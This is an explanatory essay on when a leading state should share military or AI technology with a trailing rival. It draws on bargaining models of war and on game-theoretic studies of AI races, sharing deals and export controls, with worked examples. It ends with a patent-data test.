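# When leading states share military or AI capabilities with trailing rivals

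## What a leader can share, and why rivals distrust each other's promises

In a technology-sharing bargain between two rival states, the state that is ahead in a powerful technology (the leader) shares part of it with the state that is behind (the laggard), and the laggard agrees to limit what it develops. The gap between them can be measured in discoveries, years or performance. The best-known offers concerned nuclear technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace how scientists and policymakers sought, from 1944 onwards, to prevent an atomic arms race while spreading the benefits of atomic energy. The best-known result was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later tied help with civilian nuclear energy to a promise not to build nuclear weapons. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager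 (2022) ask whether states competing over artificial intelligence could strike a similar deal.

A state that gives technology to a rival may be arming it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether the nuclear arrangement has done more harm than good. The trailing state also has reason to be suspicious, because it gives up a programme it controls in exchange for help that a rival can stop. Whether an offer makes sense therefore depends on what the leader shares and whether either side has reason to believe the other.

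### Five things a leader can hand over

The boldest option is to share the weapon technology itself, such as a warhead design or the trained parameters of a military AI model. This closes the gap directly and permanently, because the rival keeps what it has learned even if relations worsen.

Much related civilian technology, such as power reactors, is dual-use, meaning that it also serves military ends. Safety and security technology makes a rival's systems less prone to accident, theft or unauthorised use. Between 1994 and 1999, American laboratories worked with Chinese ones on preventing nuclear accidents and theft, and they did the same with Russian ones until 2005. A leader can also let a rival use a product without sharing the know-how, either by selling a finished machine or by answering queries to an AI model that stays on the leader's computers. The leader can then cut off the supply.

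A leader that wants restraint from a rival might offer money instead of technology. States have settled disputes with cash before. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) cites the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, and notes that President McKinley, hoping to avoid a war over Cuba, explored in 1898 whether Spain would sell it.

The categories overlap in practice. Engineers who install a reactor also train the people who will run it, and a safety device may reveal something about the weapon it fits.

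Who receives the technology matters as much as what it is. A leader that equips an ally usually wants the ally to be stronger, but when it shares with a rival, the rival's added strength is a drawback. A leader might still give a rival a method for preventing accidental launches and ask for nothing in return, because an accident would hurt the leader too. The rival doesn't have to promise anything to receive such a gift, but a bargain depends on promises from both sides, and rivals distrust each other's promises.

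### Why a deal that both sides want can still fail

The standard account of that problem comes from research on the causes of war. It also applies to other conflicts, because "war" in these models can stand for any costly contest that the two sides could settle by agreement, including an arms race or an embargo.

Fearon starts from the fact that fighting is expensive. Suppose two states must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p and war would cost the two sides shares c(A) and c(B) of the total, both prefer every division that gives A a share between p − c(A) and p + c(B). This range exists because war is costly, however lopsided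 the balance of power is. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on a division within it.

Fearon's first answer is private information. If each side in the example feels sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains from exaggerating its strength, and a state that reveals how it would win may help its enemy stop it. This matters for technology because much of a state's advantage may lie in what its rival does not know.

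His other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and no one can enforce it. This can happen even when the two states know everything about each other.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives more weight to this second mechanism. Models based on private information imply that states would not fight if they knew the truth. Powell finds this a strange reading of 1939, when Britain went to war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell also treats Fearon's third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, as a commitment problem, though Fearon had kept it separate. Two states quarrelling over an indivisible territory could avoid a battle by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning it, but the loser would not honour the draw.

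### A worked example

Commitment problems are most severe before a power shift, a change in the two sides' relative strength that alters what each can demand later. An example with invented numbers shows how such a shift can destroy a deal.

Two states divide one unit of value in every period, forever. Both discount the future at 0.9, so a unit in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and a constant share in every period is worth ten times that share. One state is declining and the other is rising. War destroys 0.1 per period, whether it starts now or one period later. After these losses, the declining state can expect 0.7 per period if it fights now, but only 0.2 if it waits one period. The rising state would therefore get 0.2 per period from a war now and 0.7 from a war later.

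To the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.0. The rising state would like to buy it off, and today it can hand over the entire unit. From the next period on, though, it will be strong, and it will concede only what keeps the other side from fighting, which is 0.2. Both states can see this coming, so a promise of anything more carries no weight. The best credible offer is

1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10) = 2.8

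and the declining state fights. This is a preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

Suppose an outside authority could hold the rising state to a promise of 0.7 per period. The declining state would get 7.0 in total, the same as from war, and the rising state would keep 0.3 per period, worth 3.0 in total, compared with 2.0 from war. If the promise were slightly higher, both states would do better than by fighting, so there would be no war. Without the outside authority, they fight only because no one can enforce the promise.

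The example follows Fearon in assuming that the rising state dictates terms once it is strong. Powell assumes only that the rising state will never accept less than it could win by fighting. It can then promise the declining state up to 0.3 per period, which raises the offer to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, still far short of the 7.0 the declining state would get from war now. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the surplus that peace saves. Here peace saves 1.0, because the whole stream is worth 10 and a war now would leave the declining state 7.0 and the rising state 2.0. The rising state's value for war climbs from 2.0 today to 7.0 next period, or 6.3 in today's terms, a shift of 4.3. Had its expected share from war risen only from 0.2 to 0.3, the shift would have been 0.7, less than the surplus, and a deal would have held.

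In Fearon's account, neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. He stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. German leaders in 1914 had roughly this worry about growing Russian power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, raises a broader doubt. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in fighting is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon's theory is therefore more useful for identifying fragile deals than for predicting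 which of them will fail.

### When the thing traded is itself a source of power

In the worked example, the shift in power comes from outside the bargain, perhaps from economic growth, but when a state shares technology, the concession itself shifts the balance. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this kind of bargain with territory in mind. A state that cedes land may later face a stronger neighbour with larger demands, so one might expect it to fight rather than cede any land at all.

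In Fearon's model, the weaker side mostly does not fight. As long as a small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side takes as much territory in each period as it can without making war worthwhile for the weaker side. Each concession is much smaller than it would be if the territory had no military value. In the simplest version, with the discount of 0.9 used above, it is a tenth of what the state would otherwise have conceded at once. If a little more territory greatly improves a state's chances in war, the side that starts ahead eventually takes over the other, but if it improves them only a little, the two settle into a rough balance.

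War is again the outcome when a small concession suddenly makes the state receiving it more powerful, as when the land in question includes the only mountain pass. That state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new power. Powell later showed that the increase has to be substantial. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, control of the pass must raise the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points for fighting to be certain.

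When a leader shares technology, it shifts power by its own choice, as a state does when it cedes territory. The leader keeps its own copy of whatever it shares, so it loses only relative strength, but it cannot take back knowledge the way it could reoccupy land. The five kinds of sharing also differ in how easily they can be divided into small steps. Stafford and Trager observe that almost having a nuclear weapon is worth little, and that a state's capabilities change abruptly once it makes the last breakthrough. A leader that supplies the missing piece of a weapon design therefore shifts a lot of power at once, like a state that cedes a mountain pass. A leader that sells reactor fuel a year at a time, or access to a computing service by the month, shifts power in small steps and can stop.

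A leader that dislikes the shift in power from sharing can keep its technology instead of going to war. So when this commitment problem prevents a sharing deal, the race usually continues.

The laggard faces the same problem in reverse. If it stops work on the most dangerous technology while the leader continues, the gap grows, and the leader has less and less reason to keep sharing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to a possible American lead in AI. They call a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it. They worry that foreign governments might take preventive action if they came to expect an AI-enabled American advantage large enough to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but the belief could do damage even if it is mistaken. The analysts they cite disagree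 widely about how likely a preventive conflict would be.

### Ways around the problem

The mechanism that makes sharing dangerous can also make it useful. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because a less threatening state is less likely to be attacked. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) formalizes this point, proving that war never occurs in a two-period model where states can trade military capabilities as well as territory, however large the coming shift in power. The rising state gives up enough capability in the first period to make its promises about the second believable. A leader that is pulling away from its rival is in the same position as this rising state, so sharing can make it safer.

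The theorem assumes that both sides know everything relevant and that states can transfer power in whatever amounts they need. Chadefaux shows how third parties, domestic politics and capabilities that do not transfer cleanly can make war possible again. His historical examples show that states do bargain over power, but not that this prevents war. On 30 July 1914, for example, the French prime minister ordered troops to pull back ten kilometres from the German border, but Germany declared war on France four days later.

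*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) gives nearly the opposite advice for trade. When opening a market would make the stakes large, a rising state may do better to keep some barriers, so that its rival has less to gain from a trade war. In the paper's account of American relations with China, barriers kept the peace until China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Freer trade then raised the stakes while power kept shifting, and the United States started a trade war in 2018. A single case, matched to the model after the fact, is weak support, but it is a reminder that ordinary trade can shift power too.

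Without an outside enforcer, states must rely on self-enforcing agreements, which each side keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. Usually, it would lose the other side's future cooperation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models a deal between states as a bargain over terms followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both lose if they keep cheating. Caring about the future makes states more likely to keep such a deal, but it also makes the deal harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last.

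This kind of enforcement works better with a continuing flow of shared technology than with a single payment, which the laggard could take before resuming development. Stafford and Trager argue that sharing also helps by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race. But the threat of ending cooperation deters betrayal only if the injured party can still carry it out afterward. Fearon illustrates this limit with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, however long they expect to share the town, because the one who is betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

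## The case for sharing in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain in which the laggard stops researching the most dangerous technology and the leader regularly gives it slightly outdated discoveries. Receiving these discoveries preserves the laggard's threat to resume the race. In return, the leader is certain to finish first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

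Stafford and Trager circulated the paper in July 2022 and marked it preliminary. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Stafford worked, still gave that date in 2026 on its publications page, *International institutions and agreements*. Proposals for AI treaties have since included similar offers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would monitor AI and promote access to its benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that proposes its own treaty, discusses incentives alongside auditing and verification. Stafford and Trager ask when both sides would keep such a deal if nobody could enforce it.

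### How the game works

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states compete over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Every unit is useful in itself and builds directly on the one before. One of the units not yet discovered is transformative AI, which gives a lasting advantage to whichever state reaches it first, but neither state knows which unit it is.

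In each period, a state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Chance then determines whether the research produces a discovery and whether it causes a failure, which harms both states. Finally, the state that is ahead chooses how much of its extra knowledge to give the other. Once either state reaches transformative AI, neither has any more moves. In every later period, the winner collects a prize and the loser bears a cost.

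| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's main example |
|---|---|---|
| ν | chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| φ | chance that a period of research causes a failure | φ × λ = 0.25 |
| λ | cost of one failure to each state | see above |
| α | benefit per period from one unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
| τ | winner's prize per period | 1 |
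| κ | loser's cost per period | 4 |
| δ | discount factor | 0.95 |

Stafford and Trager define failures broadly to include accidents, misuse by terrorists or criminals, and changes that make a military crisis more dangerous. One of their examples is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms drove a sell-off that briefly destroyed more than a trillion dollars of wealth.

With the values in the table, a leader that does all the research has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI in each period (0.4 × 0.1), so the wait averages 25 periods. In that time, a laggard that does its own research may by luck make several discoveries while the leader makes none, and overtake it.

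### The bargain

Without a deal, the states race. Depending on the parameter values, the trailing state either keeps researching until one state wins (a "perpetual race" in Stafford and Trager's terms) or drops out once it has fallen far enough behind (a "limited race").

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery, it passes one older unit to the laggard, so the gap stays the same. A leader with 6 units facing a laggard with 3 would discover its seventh unit and hand over the fourth. The leader stops sharing once its latest discovery proves to be transformative AI. If the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, both states return to racing and never cooperate again. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger.

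The laggard's knowledge grows at almost the same average rate as if it had done the work itself, but it has no research costs. Since the leader has already tried out whatever it shares, the laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. In the main example, the two states together save 1.5 per period, which is the laggard's research cost of 1 plus expected losses from failures of 0.25 for each side. Stafford and Trager add that a leader with no competitor close behind would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, though they don't model this.

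A leader can share in many ways, from training foreign scientists to merely refraining from export controls. The trailing state could also continue research in neighbouring fields, provided this did not bring it close to the forbidden breakthrough.

The deal is nonetheless harsh for the laggard, which agrees to lose the race and will incur κ like any other loser once the leader reaches transformative AI. The deal also does not restrain the leader, which continues its research and causes as many failures as before. Transformative AI therefore arrives at nearly the same time as it would have in a race. A government that mainly wanted to slow AI down would gain little from the deal, though it would suit one that wanted fewer competitors and fewer accidents along the way.

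### What one shared discovery costs the leader

The two states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit of knowledge that only it has. Suppose again that the leader has 6 units and the laggard 3, and that each unit yields 0.9 per period. Each state earns 0.45 from each of the 3 units they have in common, or 1.35. The leader also earns 2.7 from its 3 exclusive units, for a total of 4.05.

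If the leader shares one unit, the common stock grows to 4 and each state earns 1.8 from it. The leader earns another 1.8 from its 2 remaining exclusive units. Its income falls from 4.05 to 3.6, while the laggard's rises from 1.35 to 1.8. The total stays at 5.4, so sharing transfers 0.45 per period from the leader to the laggard. At a discount factor of 0.95, a steady income is worth 20 times its amount per period, so the leader gives up 0.45 × 20 = 9.

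That figure holds only if the laggard would otherwise have gone without the knowledge. But withholding a discovery sets off the race, and the laggard then makes its own discoveries, each of which lowers the leader's payoff by the same 0.45 per period. Because both states make discoveries at the same rate, withholding gives the leader, on average, a lead one unit larger than under the deal. This advantage lasts only until transformative AI arrives, because the deal also lets the leader keep its final discovery to itself. For a leader too far ahead to be caught, the gain from withholding is about 5.1 instead of 9. The laggard's failures would lower that leader's payoff by about 2.8.

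So a leader with nothing to fear from its rival would break the deal, but one that might still lose may have reason to keep it. The winner gains 1 point per period and the loser loses 4, so coming second instead of first leaves a state 5 points worse off per period, or 100 in total from the moment transformative AI arrives. Even after discounting for the long wait until then, a modest chance of defeat can outweigh the two or three points the leader would gain by cheating.

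### Why the size of the gap matters

A large lead can prevent a race, because a state with no chance of winning has no reason to compete. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and their first proposition is that it holds only if the benefit of ordinary AI knowledge, α, is below some threshold.

In the main example, the laggard is so far behind that it will never reach transformative AI first. A period of research lowers its payoff by 1.25, including the expected harm to it from its own failures. In return it gets a 40% chance of a unit of knowledge worth 0.45 in every later period, which has a present value of about 3.4. The laggard therefore keeps doing research for the benefits of ordinary AI. It would stop without receiving technology from the leader only if α were below about 0.33.

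Between about 0.33 and 0.5, even a laggard hopelessly far behind would keep researching if it received nothing, but a leader far ahead would choose to share, because its rival's failures would harm it more than withholding could benefit it. Above 0.5, the threshold in this example, a leader far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries and tolerate its rival's failures, so a very large gap leads to a perpetual race.

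Stafford and Trager's second proposition covers this last situation. When α is above the threshold but not too high, a race may be avoidable only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect. The proposition also requires that discoveries come often enough, that each is unlikely to be transformative AI, and that the stakes of winning (τ + κ) are high enough. They established it partly by numerical computation. These conditions are sufficient, so deals may also be possible in cases the proposition doesn't cover.

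In the main example, a laggard that races wins 35% of the time from one unit behind, 24% from two, 17% from three and 12% from four. Solving the model for each state's choices gives the present value of its net gain from breaking the deal. A deal holds only where both states would lose by breaking it.

| Gap | Laggard, κ = 4 | Leader, κ = 4 | Laggard, κ = 1 | Leader, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
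| 1 | +4.1 | −3.3 | −2.5 | +1.2 |
| 2 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −5.9 | +1.7 |
| 3 | −5.8 | +0.5 | −7.8 | +1.9 |

Stafford and Trager report that when κ is 4, both states keep the deal only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard breaks it because a 35% chance of winning is worth more to it than free knowledge. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader breaks it because it can withhold its latest discovery and race from four units ahead, with only a 12% risk of defeat, most of it far in the future.

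The result counts against building a commanding lead before offering terms. In this example, a leader that moved from two units ahead to three would no longer have a reason to honour the terms. The laggard would foresee this, refuse the offer and keep racing. An early offer can also fail, because a laggard only one unit behind would rather keep racing than accept.

If ordinary AI is valuable enough, both states have so much to gain from exclusive knowledge that no gap between them supports a deal. With moderate stakes, a deal can hold at a gap of a single unit, but Stafford and Trager warn that this may happen only because knowledge comes in whole units in their model. If it grew smoothly, there might always be some very small gap at which the laggard would prefer to race.

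### Why higher stakes help

The columns for κ = 1 show the same contest with a milder penalty for losing. The laggard would now accept a deal at any gap, since it has less to gain from racing. The leader would refuse at every gap, because it now loses 40 in total by coming second instead of first, down from 100, so the danger of defeat no longer outweighs what it gains by withholding.

Higher stakes therefore make the laggard more eager to race when it is close, and the leader more eager to avoid a race. A deal is still possible because the laggard's chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so at some distance it will accept the deal whatever the prize. Higher stakes also extend the range of gaps over which the leader is worried enough to share. Once that range reaches the distance at which the laggard will accept, both states are willing to make the deal.

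This result, the paper's most surprising, depends on the assumption that states cannot go faster by being careless. In the model, a state either does research or does not, and its chance of causing a failure is fixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two other models in which the incentive to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. If states could make that trade, high stakes would make any race that broke out more dangerous, even if they also made a deal easier to reach. Stafford and Trager list the choice between speed and safety among the things they have yet to model.

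Fudenberg and Koh's own model raises a different doubt, about whether the leader needs to offer anything in return for restraint. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is for the leader to advance a chosen distance beyond safety research and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable.

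In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no technology changes hands, and the roles are the reverse of those in Stafford and Trager's, with the leader pausing while the follower races to catch up. The difference comes largely from how much harm a failure does. In Stafford and Trager's model, a failure harms both states but they survive it, so the leader never has a reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a failure can eliminate both competitors. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a leader should find a sharing deal most useful when the shared danger is serious, but not serious enough to make the leader slow down without a deal.

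### A third competitor

Adding a third state weakens the bargain for both sides. The leader shares its technology to be certain of finishing first. If two rivals are equally close behind, a deal with one does not give it that certainty, so it would have to share with both. The laggard gives up its own research and might still lose to a state outside the agreement. Stafford and Trager leave cases with more players to later work. Their historical case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, involved many countries, but they treat it as a bargain between two groups.

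Stafford and Trager say that the model can also describe research by private firms, as long as each state has better access to its own firms' technology than its rival has. A government could secure that advantage with export controls, for example, but these would not give it the power to hand over a company's discoveries. If a leading state's firms refused to share their research, the state could not deliver what it had promised, and in the model a missed delivery restarts the race whatever the reason.

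### War, sabotage and second place

In the model, neither state can attack the other. A laggard that expects the leader to win and gain a lasting advantage can only research or wait. Real states have other options, including attack, and the logic of preventive war suggests that a laggard might use them as the leader neared the breakthrough. The deal does nothing to remove this motive, since it guarantees the outcome the laggard fears.

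Threats of attack could also support a deal. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026) in which the United States and China sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. A laggard with that ability could punish a leader that broke the deal, even if the laggard was too far behind to race. This might make sharing possible at gaps where the leader would otherwise cheat. A leader with the same ability would have less reason to share, because a state that can wreck its rival's programme has less need to offer capabilities in return for restraint.

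Another strong assumption is that the contest ends as soon as one state reaches transformative AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long restraint on AI can last, includes scenarios in which the losing follower continues until it reaches the same level. If second place only means arriving later, the loser's disadvantage is temporary, and the stakes are lower than a permanent κ would suggest. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, that makes sharing harder to sustain, because the leader has less to fear from a race. The argument for their bargain is therefore strongest if the first state to reach transformative AI will keep its advantage.

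### Measuring the gap

All of this depends on the size of the gap, and in the main example the window for a deal is one unit of research wide. The model also assumes that each state knows exactly how much the other knows. Stafford and Trager say they do not study how to measure a unit of research in practice, which they consider secondary to working out the incentives. As substitutes, they suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or the parties could agree on a list of milestones and a schedule for disclosing them.

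*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that knowledge consists of a body of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it, so it should not be treated as an amount. A state therefore cannot transfer it like a commodity. The same file of results could help one laboratory catch up with the leader but teach another nothing. A leader that shared what it considered one unit might close the gap completely or hardly change it.

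Measuring the gap in months avoids counting discoveries, but there is more than one way to do it. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. Suppose the follower is where the leader was six months ago, but works twice as fast as the leader did over those six months. Its calendar lag is six months and its catch-up time is three. A deal to release all research older than six months would keep the calendar lag steady, but the follower's threat to overtake depends more on the catch-up time.

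How a leader measures the capability gap affects how it judges an offer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that governments' incentives when they join an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap, and assumes for its analysis that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Stafford and Trager's model does not show whether seven months corresponds to a gap of one, two or ten units. The model supports the claim that a middle-sized gap can be the only workable one, but a government cannot use it to determine whether it is in that position.

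States also misjudge each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, which raises the risk of disaster, while a state that learns it is far behind may concede. Misjudgments could help or hurt a sharing deal. In the main example, a leader that is three units ahead but believes the gap is two would keep the deal, while one that is two units ahead but believes the gap is three would break it. Stafford and Trager also examine versions in which one side can hide research or discoveries, and find that deals remain possible for some parameter values.

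Finally, the leader may not control how much the laggard learns. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a flow of algorithmic knowledge from the leader to the laggard that needs no agreement and stops only if the laggard gets ahead. Because the laggard would have picked up part of what the leader offers anyway, the offer is worth less to the laggard, and the leader gives up less by making it. The deal would have to offer knowledge that does not leak, such as methods that only insiders know how to use.

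### Whether shared technology is safe

Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard runs no risk of failure with technology the leader has shared. They argue that the leader has already found the faults and can share its operating procedures and regulations along with the designs. This is plausible for design defects. But their definition of failure also includes harm from how a state uses a technology or fails to regulate it, and the assumption is less plausible there because one state's experience is a poor guide to how another will behave.

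In the main example, with a gap of 2, the leader is only 0.8 better off keeping the deal than breaking it. If the laggard's use of shared technology caused failures at more than about 30% of the rate its own research would have, that advantage would disappear and the leader would withhold the technology. A smaller lead would give the leader a wider margin, but at a gap of 1 the laggard defects.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, gives some support to keeping the laggard a step behind. It studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If hostility between the two sides is only moderate, or the laggard's abilities are limited, the laggard leaves risky technology unused while it is behind. A bargain that keeps the gap constant would leave such a laggard in the position where it holds back,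 whereas one that closed the gap might remove its reason for caution.

Even a deal that suits both states may be bad for everyone else. Stafford and Trager count only the two competitors' gains and losses. They suggest that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research might be better for humanity than a deal that lets the leader continue. For more benign technologies, third countries could lose if less competition meant slower progress.

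### What each government would have to accept

A more recent proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the leader give up much more. The United States and China would strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads the technology's power widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing.

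Stafford and Trager's bargain is of that second kind. The leader keeps its lead and wins the race, which should make the terms easier to defend in Washington than those of Plan A. In the model, the laggard accepts because the alternative is a race it would probably lose at considerable expense. The payoffs don't include a government's concern for its standing for its own sake, or its doubts about the leader's estimate of its chances, either of which might well lead it to refuse.

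History gives little reason to expect a trailing great power to accept restraint in return for sharing. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider non-proliferation, combined with norms about use, the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent. But they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it. They also observe that IAEA inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. The bargain offers the trailing state a steady supply of ordinary AI, which is a poor substitute for transformative AI if transformative AI is as decisive as the model assumes.

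## The case for withholding technology from a rival

A leading state that doubts its rival would keep a promise of restraint can decline to share anything. The United States took roughly this position towards the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and similar reasoning underlies its present controls on AI chips for China. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official responsible for trade security, made the case in a late 1987 interview, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Jewry (4)* folder. He thought the American defence budget kept growing mainly because so much Western technology had reached the Soviets, and that taxpayers therefore lost far more from such trade than companies earned. He saw no reason even to encourage Soviet economic reform, since success would make the country stronger.

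Paul Freedenberg, a Commerce Department official, favoured lighter controls but agreed with Bryen about the core technologies. Most of what the Soviets lacked, such as good computers and telephone systems, was dual-use, and he stressed that the United States would not sell them the equipment to make these products. A leader cannot take back know-how once it has shared it, and a rival strengthened by it can demand more in later disputes.

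Companies have little reason to worry about strengthening a rival state. Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik (2026) point out in *The Battle over Knowledge* that when a multinational spreads knowledge abroad, neither its accounts nor market prices reflect the rival's strategic gain. A firm may therefore be eager to sell technology that its government would be wise to keep. The National Academy of Sciences took the opposing view in a 1987 report, which Bryen called sloppy. It concluded that export controls hurt the American economy and did not keep critical technology from the Soviets.

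### A model of guns and butter

Bryen's argument depends on how much of the shared technology ends up in the rival's arsenal. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues study this in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (2025) with a "guns-versus-butter" model, in which each country divides its resources between arms and consumption.

The two countries have equal resources, but the leader's productivity, A, is higher than the laggard's, B. If the leader makes G units of arms, it has A − G units of goods left, and if the laggard makes g units of arms, it has B − g left. The technology is dual-use in a strict sense, because it raises the output of arms and goods equally.

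The leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard whether to accept it. Both then choose how much to arm. With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own goods. Otherwise there is conflict, in which all the goods go into a common pool and each country takes a share equal to its share of the arms. The leader's expected payoff is

σ × (A − G) + (1 − σ) × G/(G + g) × (A + B − G − g)

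If peace were certain, neither country would arm, and the leader would not care whether the laggard had its technology. When conflict is possible, each country adds arms until the goods it gives up to produce one more unit equal the goods that unit would win. If both have enough resources to reach that point, they end up with the same quantity of arms, (1 − σ)(A + B)/4 each, so a technological lead gives no military advantage.

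A laggard that is far enough behind cannot afford that quantity. It then puts everything into arms and lives on what it can seize. Setting (1 − σ)(A + B)/4 equal to B shows that this happens when

B < A × (1 − σ)/(3 + σ)

With no chance of peace, the threshold is a third of the leader's productivity. With an even chance, it is a seventh.

When its technology improves, the laggard produces more goods for given quantities of arms, so the leader has more to win in a conflict. But the improvement also leads both countries to arm more, which takes goods out of the pool. Above the threshold, the first effect is larger, and the leader gains (1 − σ)/4 for each unit increase in the laggard's productivity. Below the threshold, the laggard puts the whole improvement into arms and adds nothing to the pool, so the leader loses.

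The table applies these formulas to a leader with a productivity of 100 and no chance of peace.

| Laggard's productivity | Laggard's arms | Leader's arms | Goods left to contest | Leader's share | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 17.9 | 82.1 | 78% | 64.2 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 75 | 67% | 50 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50% | 33.3 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

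### The low-technology trap

A leader that shares everything moves the laggard to the bottom row, where the leader's payoff is 50. It would therefore share with a laggard whose productivity is above 12.5 and refuse one below that. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, because the leader withholds its technology from a laggard that is far behind, and the laggard can't catch up without it.

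More laggards fall into the trap when they are bad at absorbing technology. If a laggard could reach only half the leader's productivity, the leader would end up with 37.5 and would refuse to share with any laggard below about 26. If it could reach no more than a third, the leader would never share. Fewer laggards fall into the trap when peace is more likely. With even odds of peace and full absorption, the leader would refuse only those below about 5. A laggard in the trap might still oppose measures that made peace more likely, because it depends on what it seizes.

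In this model, sharing some capability can leave the leader worse off than sharing none or sharing fully. The leader's payoff is 42 when the laggard is at 20, 33 if the laggard is raised to 33, and 50 if the laggard is raised to 100. Fearon's work on territory, by contrast, suggests that a state should hand over power in small steps.

The basic model supports a narrower policy of withholding than Bryen's, because the leader gains from sharing with a rival that is already fairly advanced. Two variations come closer to Bryen's view. If each further improvement in technology raises a country's output of goods by less, the leader may lose from sharing whatever the size of the technology gap. If the technology improves only the production of arms, the leader always loses. With purely civilian technology, the leader always wants to share, but the laggard may refuse because better civilian technology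 would lead the laggard to arm less and the leader to arm more.

### Testing the model on patents

Camacho and colleagues tested two predictions with data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018. Their outcome was the number of patents that inventors in one country obtained in another each year, across 62,176 observations. They counted countries in the top half of the world patent distribution as leaders and the rest as laggards, and used sanctions as a sign of potential conflict. They controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for changes within each country from year to year.

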